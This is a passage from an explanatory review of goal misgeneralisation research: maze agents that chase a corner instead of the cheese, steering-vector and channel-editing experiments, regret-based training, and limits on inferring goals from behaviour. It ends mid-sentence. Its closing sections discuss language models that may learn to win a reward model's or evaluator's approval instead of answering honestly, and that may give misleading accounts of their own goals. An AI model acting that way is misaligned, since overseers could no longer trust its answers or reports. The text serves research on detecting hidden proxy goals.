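This agent is also a mouse, but its mazes contain no dish, and its proxy goal is a location. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, varying the size of the top-right region where the cheese could appear. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, on a random free square in the top-right 2-by-2 block for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. Each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes.

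The mazes have up to 25 by 25 squares and no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. At every step it sees the whole maze as a 64-by-64 colour image, and it has no memory.

During training, the cheese was always in the corner square, so the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner were identical. When Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Placing the cheese within a larger region during training separates the goals to some extent, because a mouse that heads straight for the corner square will often miss cheese a few squares away. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the mouse still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

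Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with the 5-by-5 region. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. They chose it because they already knew it misgeneralised, so nothing they found inside it could count as an early warning. But they could still use it for a more basic test of whether researchers who already know roughly what an agent's goals are can find them in its activations.

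### Predicting where the mouse will go

The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour by running it once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept only the mazes where the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split, at a point they call the decision square. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

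To do better, they used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the maze by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. With three distances as features, it correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes they had not used to fit the weights, up from 71.4%. The table shows the results of removing one distance at a time.

| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
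| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from the cheese to the corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were short, and the distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most by far. Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023), in an earlier online post with the same title as the paper, give two example mazes. The mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner in the other.

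Mini and colleagues also emphasise the role of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse can only walk along corridors, so only the number of steps would matter to an agent that simply maximised its discounted reward. They infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it, as Turner had expected from the agent's training.

The evidence for this effect is thin. Removing the feature lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the feature overlaps heavily with the number of steps. The paper states that the sign of its weight was stable, yet gives a weight of −0.516 in the model with three features and +0.523 in a model with six. One of these may be a misprint. In comments on the earlier post, the team says the feature was useless in some regressions on a second set of mazes. When Mini and colleagues ran the three-feature regression on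 13 of the networks, including this one, the weight was zero for three of them and positive for a fourth. The weights of the other two features were negative for all 13.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Grietzer looked through the channels that changed when the team removed the cheese from a maze and noticed that channel 55 was positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found 11 such channels by eye.

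To check that the channels affect the mouse, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a second maze. If the channels only pass on the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should otherwise make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved to its position in the second maze.

They tested this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The mouse's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. A different cheese position often doesn't call for a different move, so the 40% is more impressive than it may look. For example, if both positions lie beyond the same fork, the mouse should turn the same way for either. The 11% shows that the channels also carry some information about the rest of the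 maze.

A second test, with a control group of channels, gave weaker results. In each of 30 mazes, the researchers measured the average change in action probabilities across all free squares.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the researchers had predicted, only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing them had more effect than replacing random channels, although the hypothesis predicted no effect. Mini and colleagues admit the result is weaker than they expected. They suspect they picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse, so any disturbance to them would have a noticeable effect. The measure also counts every square equally, including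 the many in dead ends and corridors where the mouse has only one sensible move. The 200-maze test avoids that problem, but the paper reports no comparison with random channels for that test.

### Moving the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues then tried to send the mouse to locations they chose. They set a single activation in channel 55, at the position matching the target, to 5.5 and ran the rest of the network. The channel's 16-by-16 grid covers 25 by 25 squares, so each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide. In many mazes, the mouse ignored the real cheese and walked to the target, but in others it ignored the target, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

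To measure this, they needed a score that didn't automatically punish distant targets. Even a mouse that is 90% certain to take each correct step has only a 35% chance of taking ten in a row. They therefore used the geometric mean of the probabilities along the direct route:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse takes the correct action $a_i$ at square $s_i$. If a target is three steps away and the probabilities of the correct steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, about 0.71. A route of any length would get the same score if every step had a probability of 0.71.

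The researchers removed the cheese from 13-by-13 mazes, targeted every free square in turn and averaged the scores. Editing channel 55 alone gave 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of 1.0 in each, gave 0.695. These scores reflect the probability of each step along the route, not the chance of reaching the target. On a ten-step route with a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would go straight to the target 1.3% of the time. With 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. It might still get there after a wrong step by turning back.

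The edits made the mouse more likely to reach targets at any distance from its usual route to the top-right corner, but they worked less often for targets farther from that route. In reply to a question about the earlier post, a member of the team guessed, without running the numbers, that the edits would work about half the time for the top-left corner of the largest mazes and about 14% of the time for the bottom-right.

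Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits besides those that use the 11 channels. This is plausible, since real cheese affects every part of the network that responds to it, and they had picked the channels by eye from a single layer. But the edits also imitated cheese crudely. They raised one activation per channel by the same amount everywhere, whereas real cheese produces a patch of activity whose shape and strength vary by channel. Some of the gap may therefore come from imitating cheese poorly in the right channels rather than from leaving out other channels.

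### The cheese vector

The team's first successful edit had been even simpler. They made a steering vector from one maze with and without the cheese, with the mouse at its starting square both times. If $A(m, c, s)$ stands for the layer's activations in maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $s$, the cheese vector is

$$v = A(m, c, s_{\text{start}}) - A(m, \text{no cheese}, s_{\text{start}})$$

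They then added $\alpha v$ to the activations at every step of the mouse's run, with $\alpha = -1$ to subtract the vector and $\alpha = 1$ to add it.

Suppose that, with the mouse at the starting square, one activation is 4.0 with the cheese and 0.5 without it. The vector's entry for that activation is then 3.5. Subtracting it at the starting square must give 0.5, as if there were no cheese, so a change in behaviour there would prove nothing. Once the mouse has moved, the same activation might be 4.6 with the cheese and 0.7 without it. Subtracting 3.5 now gives 1.1, which is only close to 0.7, so the experiment can test whether the mouse still ignores the cheese.

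In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but the mouse still found its way to the top right. Adding random numbers of about the same size instead made its behaviour incoherent, so the change was not just the effect of disturbing the network.

Adding the vector did not change how often the mouse turned towards the cheese. Grietzer suggested that this is because the vector affects whether the network can detect cheese at a certain place. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, but adding it would only signal cheese that the network already detects. In the invented example, the later layers might treat any value above 3 as "cheese here". Subtracting the vector lowers the activation from 4.0 to 0.5, so the network no longer detects the cheese, but adding it raises the activation to 7.5, which changes nothing.

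Grietzer's explanation implies that a cheese vector should work in another maze only if the cheese is in about the same place, and the team found this. The vector from one maze did nothing in a maze with its cheese elsewhere, but it worked in a third maze with its cheese in the same position. In general, a vector worked if the cheese positions in the two mazes were within about two squares of each other. It often made the mouse behave exactly as it did when the researchers removed the cheese, but there were exceptions, so the vector must do more than hide the cheese.

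A commenter on the earlier post noted that subtracting the images instead of the activations would erase the cheese from the picture. Subtracting activations should therefore have the same effect in any layer where the network is still decoding the image. On this view, the cheese vector provides little evidence about the mouse's goals.

### The top-right vector

To make a vector for the corner, the researchers altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a square further up in the top right. They then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The paper's main text reverses this subtraction, but the appendix gives the order described here, which is the one that fits the results.) Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. In one maze where it normally stopped short, it went all the way to the top-right square. Subtracting the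 vector did not make it less likely to go there.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | None | Mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese |
| Top-right | Mouse more likely to head for the corner | None |

Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The top-right vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from.

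Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network represents how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. If so, subtracting the vector ought to lower it. Grietzer's idea about the cheese vector suggests a simpler account that would explain both asymmetries. The altered maze differs from the original by an open path at the top right, so the vector may just represent such a path. Adding it in the original maze would make the network act as if the path were there. Subtracting it would do nothing because the original maze has no such path to hide. A direct test would be to open the path in the maze and check whether the mouse behaves the same way without the vector as it does in the original maze with the vector added.

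### Finding the cheese but not the corner

The 11 channels track the cheese, which the designers wanted the mouse to pursue. Mini and colleagues found no comparable set of channels for the corner, and their only way to influence the mouse's pursuit of it is the top-right vector, which changes the whole layer. This is partly because they recognised the cheese channels by a patch of activity that moved whenever they moved the cheese, and the corner of a given maze is fixed.

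Suppose investigators had inspected the network before its failure was known, and had only seen mazes with the cheese in the top-right region. They could have found channels that follow the cheese, changed the mouse's route by patching those channels, and drawn the mouse to chosen squares by editing them. They would have correctly concluded, on good causal evidence, that the mouse seeks cheese. But finding the intended goal in a network does not rule out another one, and they might have approved an agent that misses the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it has to choose.

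The same investigators would have needed a maze without cheese to compute the cheese vector. If they had let the mouse loose in that maze, it would have walked to the top right with nothing there to attract it. This behavioural test, a by-product of the inspection, would have exposed the proxy before the inspection did.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran the same network on a few hand-made mazes. In one maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability of over 80%. It might have just preferred going up, so they built another maze in which the route to the corner began with a step to the left. The mouse moved left with a probability of 96%, which suggests it was heading for the corner.

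They also made saliency maps. In one maze, the map was bright near the cheese while the mouse went the opposite way, towards the corner. They wondered whether the mouse was using the corner as a stop on its way to the cheese. But when they started the mouse in the corner, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%. Each test used a single maze, so the results are suggestive at best. When Trim and Grayston looked through the channels of two earlier layers, they saw none that responded specifically to the cheese. They considered that misgeneralisation might be the cause. The 11 channels a few layers later make that unlikely, since they could not respond to the cheese if the earlier layers had already lost the information about where it was.

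*Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), an online post about the last convolutional layer, has come closest to finding the proxy. It compares two mazes that differ by one piece of wall, which determines whether the path to the cheese leads up or right. Channel 121's activations differed strongly between the two mazes, and when their sum was high, the path to the cheese usually led up. Other channels seemed to mean "go right" or "go down or left".

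Following these channels led the mouse to the cheese when it was in the training region, but the post found that they often pointed along the route to the top-right corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a set of mazes with the cheese outside that region and channel 121 high, the mouse still went up 95% of the time but usually didn't find the cheese. This suggests that the proxy may lie in how the network computes its directions rather than being stored as a place.

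To test whether channel 121 mattered, the author altered its values and ran the mouse in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The share in which it found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%, a difference far too large to be chance. But the mouse also started on the bottom row, so weakening a signal for "go up" could help any mouse in these mazes, whatever its goal. Repeating the test with the cheese in the top-left corner could help distinguish the two explanations. Altering the channel should help there too if it is specifically responsible for the pull of the top-right corner, but should do harm if it only means "go up". The author also leaves open why these channels point to the top-right corner.

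### Belief or motivation

Turner, Mini and Grietzer describe channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter objected that the channel might only represent the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief could redirect the mouse without changing its motivation, just as moving a shop's pin on a map can send a customer to the wrong street without changing what the customer wants to buy.

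The team replied that a motivation has to be made of simple parts that aren't motivations themselves, and that a channel that draws the mouse to wherever the cheese appears to be is one of those parts. They also replied that the channels don't all have the same function. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. If all these channels only encoded the position of the cheese, we would expect the later layers to use them in more similar ways.

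The second reply is somewhat persuasive, but most of the evidence fits the commenter's reading at least as well. The patching results, the single-number edits and the cheese vector can all be explained as giving the mouse false information about the cheese, without changing what it does with correct information. This distinction is crucial for detecting a proxy because a mouse that avoided the cheese would also need channels that track it. Whether the mouse seeks the cheese depends on how later layers use those channels. The team acknowledged in the earlier post that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of them.

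Separating belief from motivation helps explain why the mouse ignores distant cheese. With VPT and the villager, it was unclear whether the network failed to recognise an object or recognised it and did the wrong thing. Here, channel 55 marked the cheese in various parts of the maze, including places the mouse would not go. The network had apparently detected the cheese, at least by its middle layers, but that information influenced the mouse's choice less when the cheese was far from the corner.

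### Several goals or one

Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. They were partly testing shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent many small drives, each triggered by circumstances like those in which it once led to reward. Commenting on the earlier post, Turner argues that no single goal would explain the mouse's behaviour. Going to the top-right region did not maximise reward even in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese once it got there. If the mouse had learned to maximise reward, it would always go to the cheese.

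The regression is weaker evidence that the mouse has several goals than it first appears. Suppose a mouse had one fixed objective that gave 10 points for cheese and 6 for the corner, with a discount for every step. It would go to the cheese when the cheese was close and to the corner when it wasn't. Distances would predict its choices very well even though its goal never changed. The regression's accuracy therefore shows that the mouse doesn't choose at random, but not that it switches between goals.

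The effect of the distance between the cheese and the corner is harder to explain with a fixed objective, especially in the pair of mazes where the mouse makes the longer detour but refuses the shorter one. But the effect could also come from a single cheese-seeking habit that weakens with distance from where the mouse learned it, combined with a general tendency to go up and to the right. The researchers didn't test any prediction that would distinguish two goals from one goal with a bias.

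A description with exactly two goals is too simple, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner, Mini and Grietzer at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later decided that this was a mistake and that the mouse's goals must be richer than "cheese" and "corner". Mixtures of goals may also be common. Dorn and colleagues (2023) found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in their own simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the agents' choice was "often inexplicable".

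A mixture of influences makes a proxy harder to catch by inspection, because the mouse's goal is not simply the cheese or the corner. An investigator would have to find every influence on the mouse's choice and work out how strong each one is in situations the mouse has not yet met.

### Looking for goal channels in other games

Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels in one network. They studied only the behaviour of the other maze networks, so they don't show whether those networks have similar channels.

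In a later project, researchers found a different arrangement in an agent that plays Heist, a game from the same collection. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and open the matching locks to reach a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers. When they put the keys and the gem at the end of a corridor one at a time, they found that the same channels responded to all four objects at different levels, with no separate channels for each.

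They then built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The agent could have gone directly to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. It had always needed the blue key first in training, so this habit is a proxy like the key-collecting in Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests. In both cases, the agent's behaviour was enough to reveal the proxy.

Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed which key the agent went for. Adding 4.8 to the last convolutional layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. Vectors made the same way as the cheese vector gave much less precise control. The researchers connect the effect of adding a constant to a pattern in ordinary play, in which strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit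 and rise towards zero as it collects each object. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze made the agent go to the fourth every time.

That last edit is the most convincing, because zero is within the network's normal range. The researchers could not predict which added number would lead to which key, and they don't fully understand why subtracting works. A search of this network for a "gem channel" like the mouse's cheese channels would have found none, although the agent clearly distinguished between the objects.

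*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* reports a failed search for goals in the activations of an agent trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent had about 5 million parameters and learned to gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Linear probes on its activations could predict which goal it was likely to pursue next, but probes on the raw observation did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors did not redirect the agent.

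Editing the agent's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then put the changed weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough to make the original do as well as the retrained copy. The researcher interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, not as a general mechanism that could be given any goal. The method, like a probe, can find only goals that someone has already thought of.

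## Predicting an agent's goal without looking inside

Researchers discovered the proxy goals of the CoinRun and maze agents by watching them play, and simple statistics on mazes predicted the maze agent's choices better than guessing. Testing an agent in well-chosen situations and using what its developers know about its training is therefore an easier alternative to looking inside it. Looking inside is worth the extra work only if it reveals something these methods would miss.

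### Choosing between coloured shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes containing a goal object, such as a red cross. The goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, for 3 million steps. Another 96 then trained on a second goal for the same number of steps. The researchers later added 190 agents, whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing.

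An agent that learned to reach red crosses in mazes without distractors might be seeking red things, crosses or only red crosses. To find out, Brown and Young put such agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, if any, within 200 steps. They included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

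The agents could have chosen erratically, since training had never asked them to choose between most of these objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

If one object scores 200 points more than another, the agent should prefer it 76% of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were mostly consistent. But every object in the held-out pairs also appeared in other pairs, so this result is not evidence that the scores would predict behaviour in a different kind of situation.

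Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but this depended on the particular features. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, also the colour of the walls, had the least influence. The type of network is evidently not enough to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young note that convolutional networks tend to favour shape, but Langosco and colleagues' convolutional agents usually chose the yellow gem over the red line.

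Agents often kept their early goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly valued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and hindered it from learning to value the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

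### Simulating the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them.

If $w$ is the list of ten numbers and $\phi$ marks which colour and shape an object has, the object's value is

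$$v = \phi \cdot Sw$$

The matrix $S$ allows the agent to learn some features faster than others, and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. The simulated agent reaches a lone goal with probability $P = e^v/(1+e^v)$. In each stage of training, the method takes 100 small steps that change $w$ to increase

$$J = P + \tau h(P), \qquad h(P) = -P\ln P - (1-P)\ln(1-P)$$

The term $h(P)$ is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Without distractors, the steps push the goal's value towards $1/\tau$. The next stage starts with the numbers from the previous stage. At the end, the method takes the values of the two objects in a test maze, assigns a value of 0 to reaching neither, and treats all three values as logits to get probabilities.

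Suppose every feature starts at 0, the agent learns all features equally fast, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 2. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so the second stage, training on red crosses, adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
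| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third row reproduces the pattern Brown and Young found in their real agents, in which the old goal persists, the shared feature grows stronger and the new one stays weak. In a maze with a black diamond and a black cross, this simulated agent would go to the diamond 51% of the time, to the cross 31% and to neither 19%, even though its latest training was on crosses.

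The method has 57 settings: the 55 free entries of $S$, the value of $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$. Brown and Young chose the settings that best matched the observed choices of some agents, then used the same settings for other agents. In the strictest tests, they predicted the effects of a kind of training not included in the fitting. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

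| Prediction method | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method's error was half that of blind guessing on two-stage training and slightly less than half on training with distractors. Using the whole history clearly helped, but the order of the stages made little difference overall.

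This method predicts an agent's choices from its training history, which nobody inspecting the maze agent attempted. But Brown and Young trained only one agent per history. The 140 descendants of VPT showed that tiny random differences in training can change an agent's behaviour considerably, so a new agent with the same history might choose differently. The method also needs test results from many similar agents and a list of the features that might matter. Brown and Young could write that list because they had drawn the objects, but nobody could write one for the 70,000 hours of video used to train VPT. Their ten numbers describe only colours and shapes, so they could not capture an attraction to the corner of the maze.

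### Training where the goals disagree

A distractor can change what an agent learns. If every maze with a red cross also contains a red ring, an agent that heads for anything red will waste steps on detours. Such a maze is a distinguishing level, in which the true goal and the proxy require different actions. More exactly, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true reward by more than a set amount.

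They look for such levels by measuring regret, the amount of reward that a policy $\pi$ misses in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training minimises average regret over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead has an adversary choose the mix $\Lambda$ that makes the current policy's regret as large as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

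Suppose the mouse always goes to the dish, the cheese is worth 1 point, and the cheese is somewhere other than the dish in 1% of levels. Ignoring discounting, the mouse's average regret in ordinary training is only 0.01. An adversary that presents only those levels raises the average regret to 1, so training strongly favors learning to find the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if training gets close enough to the minimax optimum. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment. The proof doesn't require knowing what the proxy is.

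In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate their regret. One method, robust prioritised level replay (PLR), samples levels from the ordinary mix and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for training. Another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the levels it keeps. The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training in three games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests.

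When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse the right goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, about a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. When ACCEL was given the best possible score for every level, it was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

That knowledge is rarely available outside a simple game. A more practical version estimates the best possible score in a level from the agent's highest score there so far. In the game of keys and chests, this made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high score in them by chance, and the method underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

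The adversary also can't select levels that never occur. When the ordinary mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some.

The same search could help test a finished agent, but high regret alone would not show that the agent has a proxy goal, because a mouse that gets lost also misses the cheese. Someone would still have to watch where the mouse goes to see whether it is pursuing something else.

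### What behaviour can reveal in theory

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why the inferred reward may be ambiguous. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each state, never changes what the agent should do. The second is that the environment may not give the agent a choice that distinguishes the candidate rewards. In the paper's example, an agent walks to square $x$ through square $y$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value $y$ and pass through it because doing so requires no detour. Moving the walls so that $x$ is far away and $y$ is close can show whether the agent values $y$.

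Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can remove the second kind of ambiguity. The experimenter first gives the agent direct choices between states to find the best and the worst, then compares each remaining state with a gamble between those two. Suppose cheese is worth 1, an empty square 0 and the dish 0.7. The mouse will keep the dish rather than accept a 50% chance of cheese, but will give it up for a 75% chance. So the dish is worth between 0.5 and 0.75, and each further gamble halves the range. After ten gambles, the experimenter knows the value to within 0.001. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

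The authors consider such control unrealistic. For instance, an experimenter who can only build walls can't offer the mouse a gamble that carries it across the maze. They give a method for choosing informative experiments from a limited set, but no method can resolve an ambiguity that remains in every available environment.

Other results need less control but assume more about the agent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that balance reward against keeping their actions random. They prove that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, reveals its reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether a set of environments is different enough, at least when the states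 can be listed in a table.

All these proofs rely on knowing how the agent turns its goal into actions. Amin and Singh assume that it acts perfectly in every environment. But a trained network may fail in an unfamiliar maze, and an experimenter who assumed it acted perfectly would mistake the failure for a preference.

Dropping the assumption altogether makes the problem impossible. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy. A mouse that always goes to the dish may want the dish and plan well. It may want to avoid the dish and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would achieve this. Or it may have no preferences and a planner that outputs the same route whatever the reward. All three explanations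 fit the mouse's behaviour in every maze, so more tests won't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences. Developers of an artificial agent know more, because they chose the training reward and can see that the agent became good at earning it. That knowledge makes it implausible that the agent is a perfectly self-defeating planner, but the evidence against this comes from the training history as well as the tests. Inspecting the network might provide more evidence, as it did for the Sokoban agent, where it showed part of how the agent chose between routes.

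Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much observers can predict without identifying the goal exactly. They assume the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training and chooses what it expects to be best. Observers can then sometimes rule out an action in a new environment, especially if the new conditions were common in training. Observers who know only that something about the environment will change cannot rule out any action.

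Bellot and colleagues first assume that observers can measure what the agent is trying to maximise. If the agent has instead learned a proxy and observers don't know how it relates to the measured reward, they again can't rule anything out from its behaviour in training. If they know a statistical link between the proxy and the reward, the behaviour gives them some information.

### When tests need help

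Few methods improve on behavioural tests when someone can name the suspected proxy and build a level that separates it from the true goal. If nobody has thought of the proxy, a search for levels where the agent has high regret may still find it, but the search only covers levels that the designers' generator can produce. The original CoinRun generator, for example, never moved the coin.

Inspecting an agent can suggest what else to vary when testing it. Saliency maps of the Amidar agent led researchers to alter the score, and the decision tree for Pong led researchers to hide the opponent's paddle. These findings were useful even without proving how the agents worked, because they suggested tests that could prove it.

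Other situations that would reveal which goal an agent has are easy to describe but hard to build. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. Even if the evaluator is right throughout training, the agent may learn to give the answers the evaluator would approve instead of the honest ones. To tell these goals apart, a tester needs a question that the evaluator gets wrong and an independent way of knowing the right answer, so the test can't be run on questions that nobody can check.

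Inspection can have the same problem. If researchers train a probe for truth on answers that the evaluator has judged correctly, "true" and "the evaluator would approve" have the same labels, just as the cheese and the dish have the same position, so the probe could learn either. To do better than the behavioural test, researchers would need evidence from inside the network that doesn't depend on the evaluator's labels, such as a mechanism that predicts the evaluator's verdict and determines the agent's answer.

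## Language-model agents: a grid-world probe and a search for a planted objective

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). It gives a logit to every possible token and then picks one, much as the mouse picks a move. Developers first train it to imitate existing text and then adjust it with rewards. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

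A language model's intended goal might be to help the user, and its proxy might be to get a high score from the reward model. Neither is an object or a place, so researchers can't separate them by moving one to another part of a maze. The model's training text also covers rewards, tests and AI systems, so its proxy can involve the training process. Researchers can ask the model about its goals, but training may have led it to give misleading answers.

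### A maze written as text

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with an easier case, where the goal is still a location. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid made of symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, with one token per square. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it wrote some reasoning before choosing a move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

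The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against a habit like the maze agent's attraction to the top-right corner.

The researchers did find that a useless key sometimes distracted the model. In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers also ran these mazes without the key but do not report how often the model took the same route.

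The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which described how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening a door. Deleting those instructions would show whether they caused the detours. Either way, changing the maze revealed the distraction without help from the probes.

### Reading a map from the activations

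As with VPT and the villager, a mistake could come from a wrong goal or a wrong picture of the surroundings. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the model's picture of the grid. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

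On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right about 39.1% of squares, and a small neural network was right about 75.7%. The researchers infer that the model encodes the grid in a non-linear way, but the design of the linear probe may explain its failure. Its score for "goal" has the form

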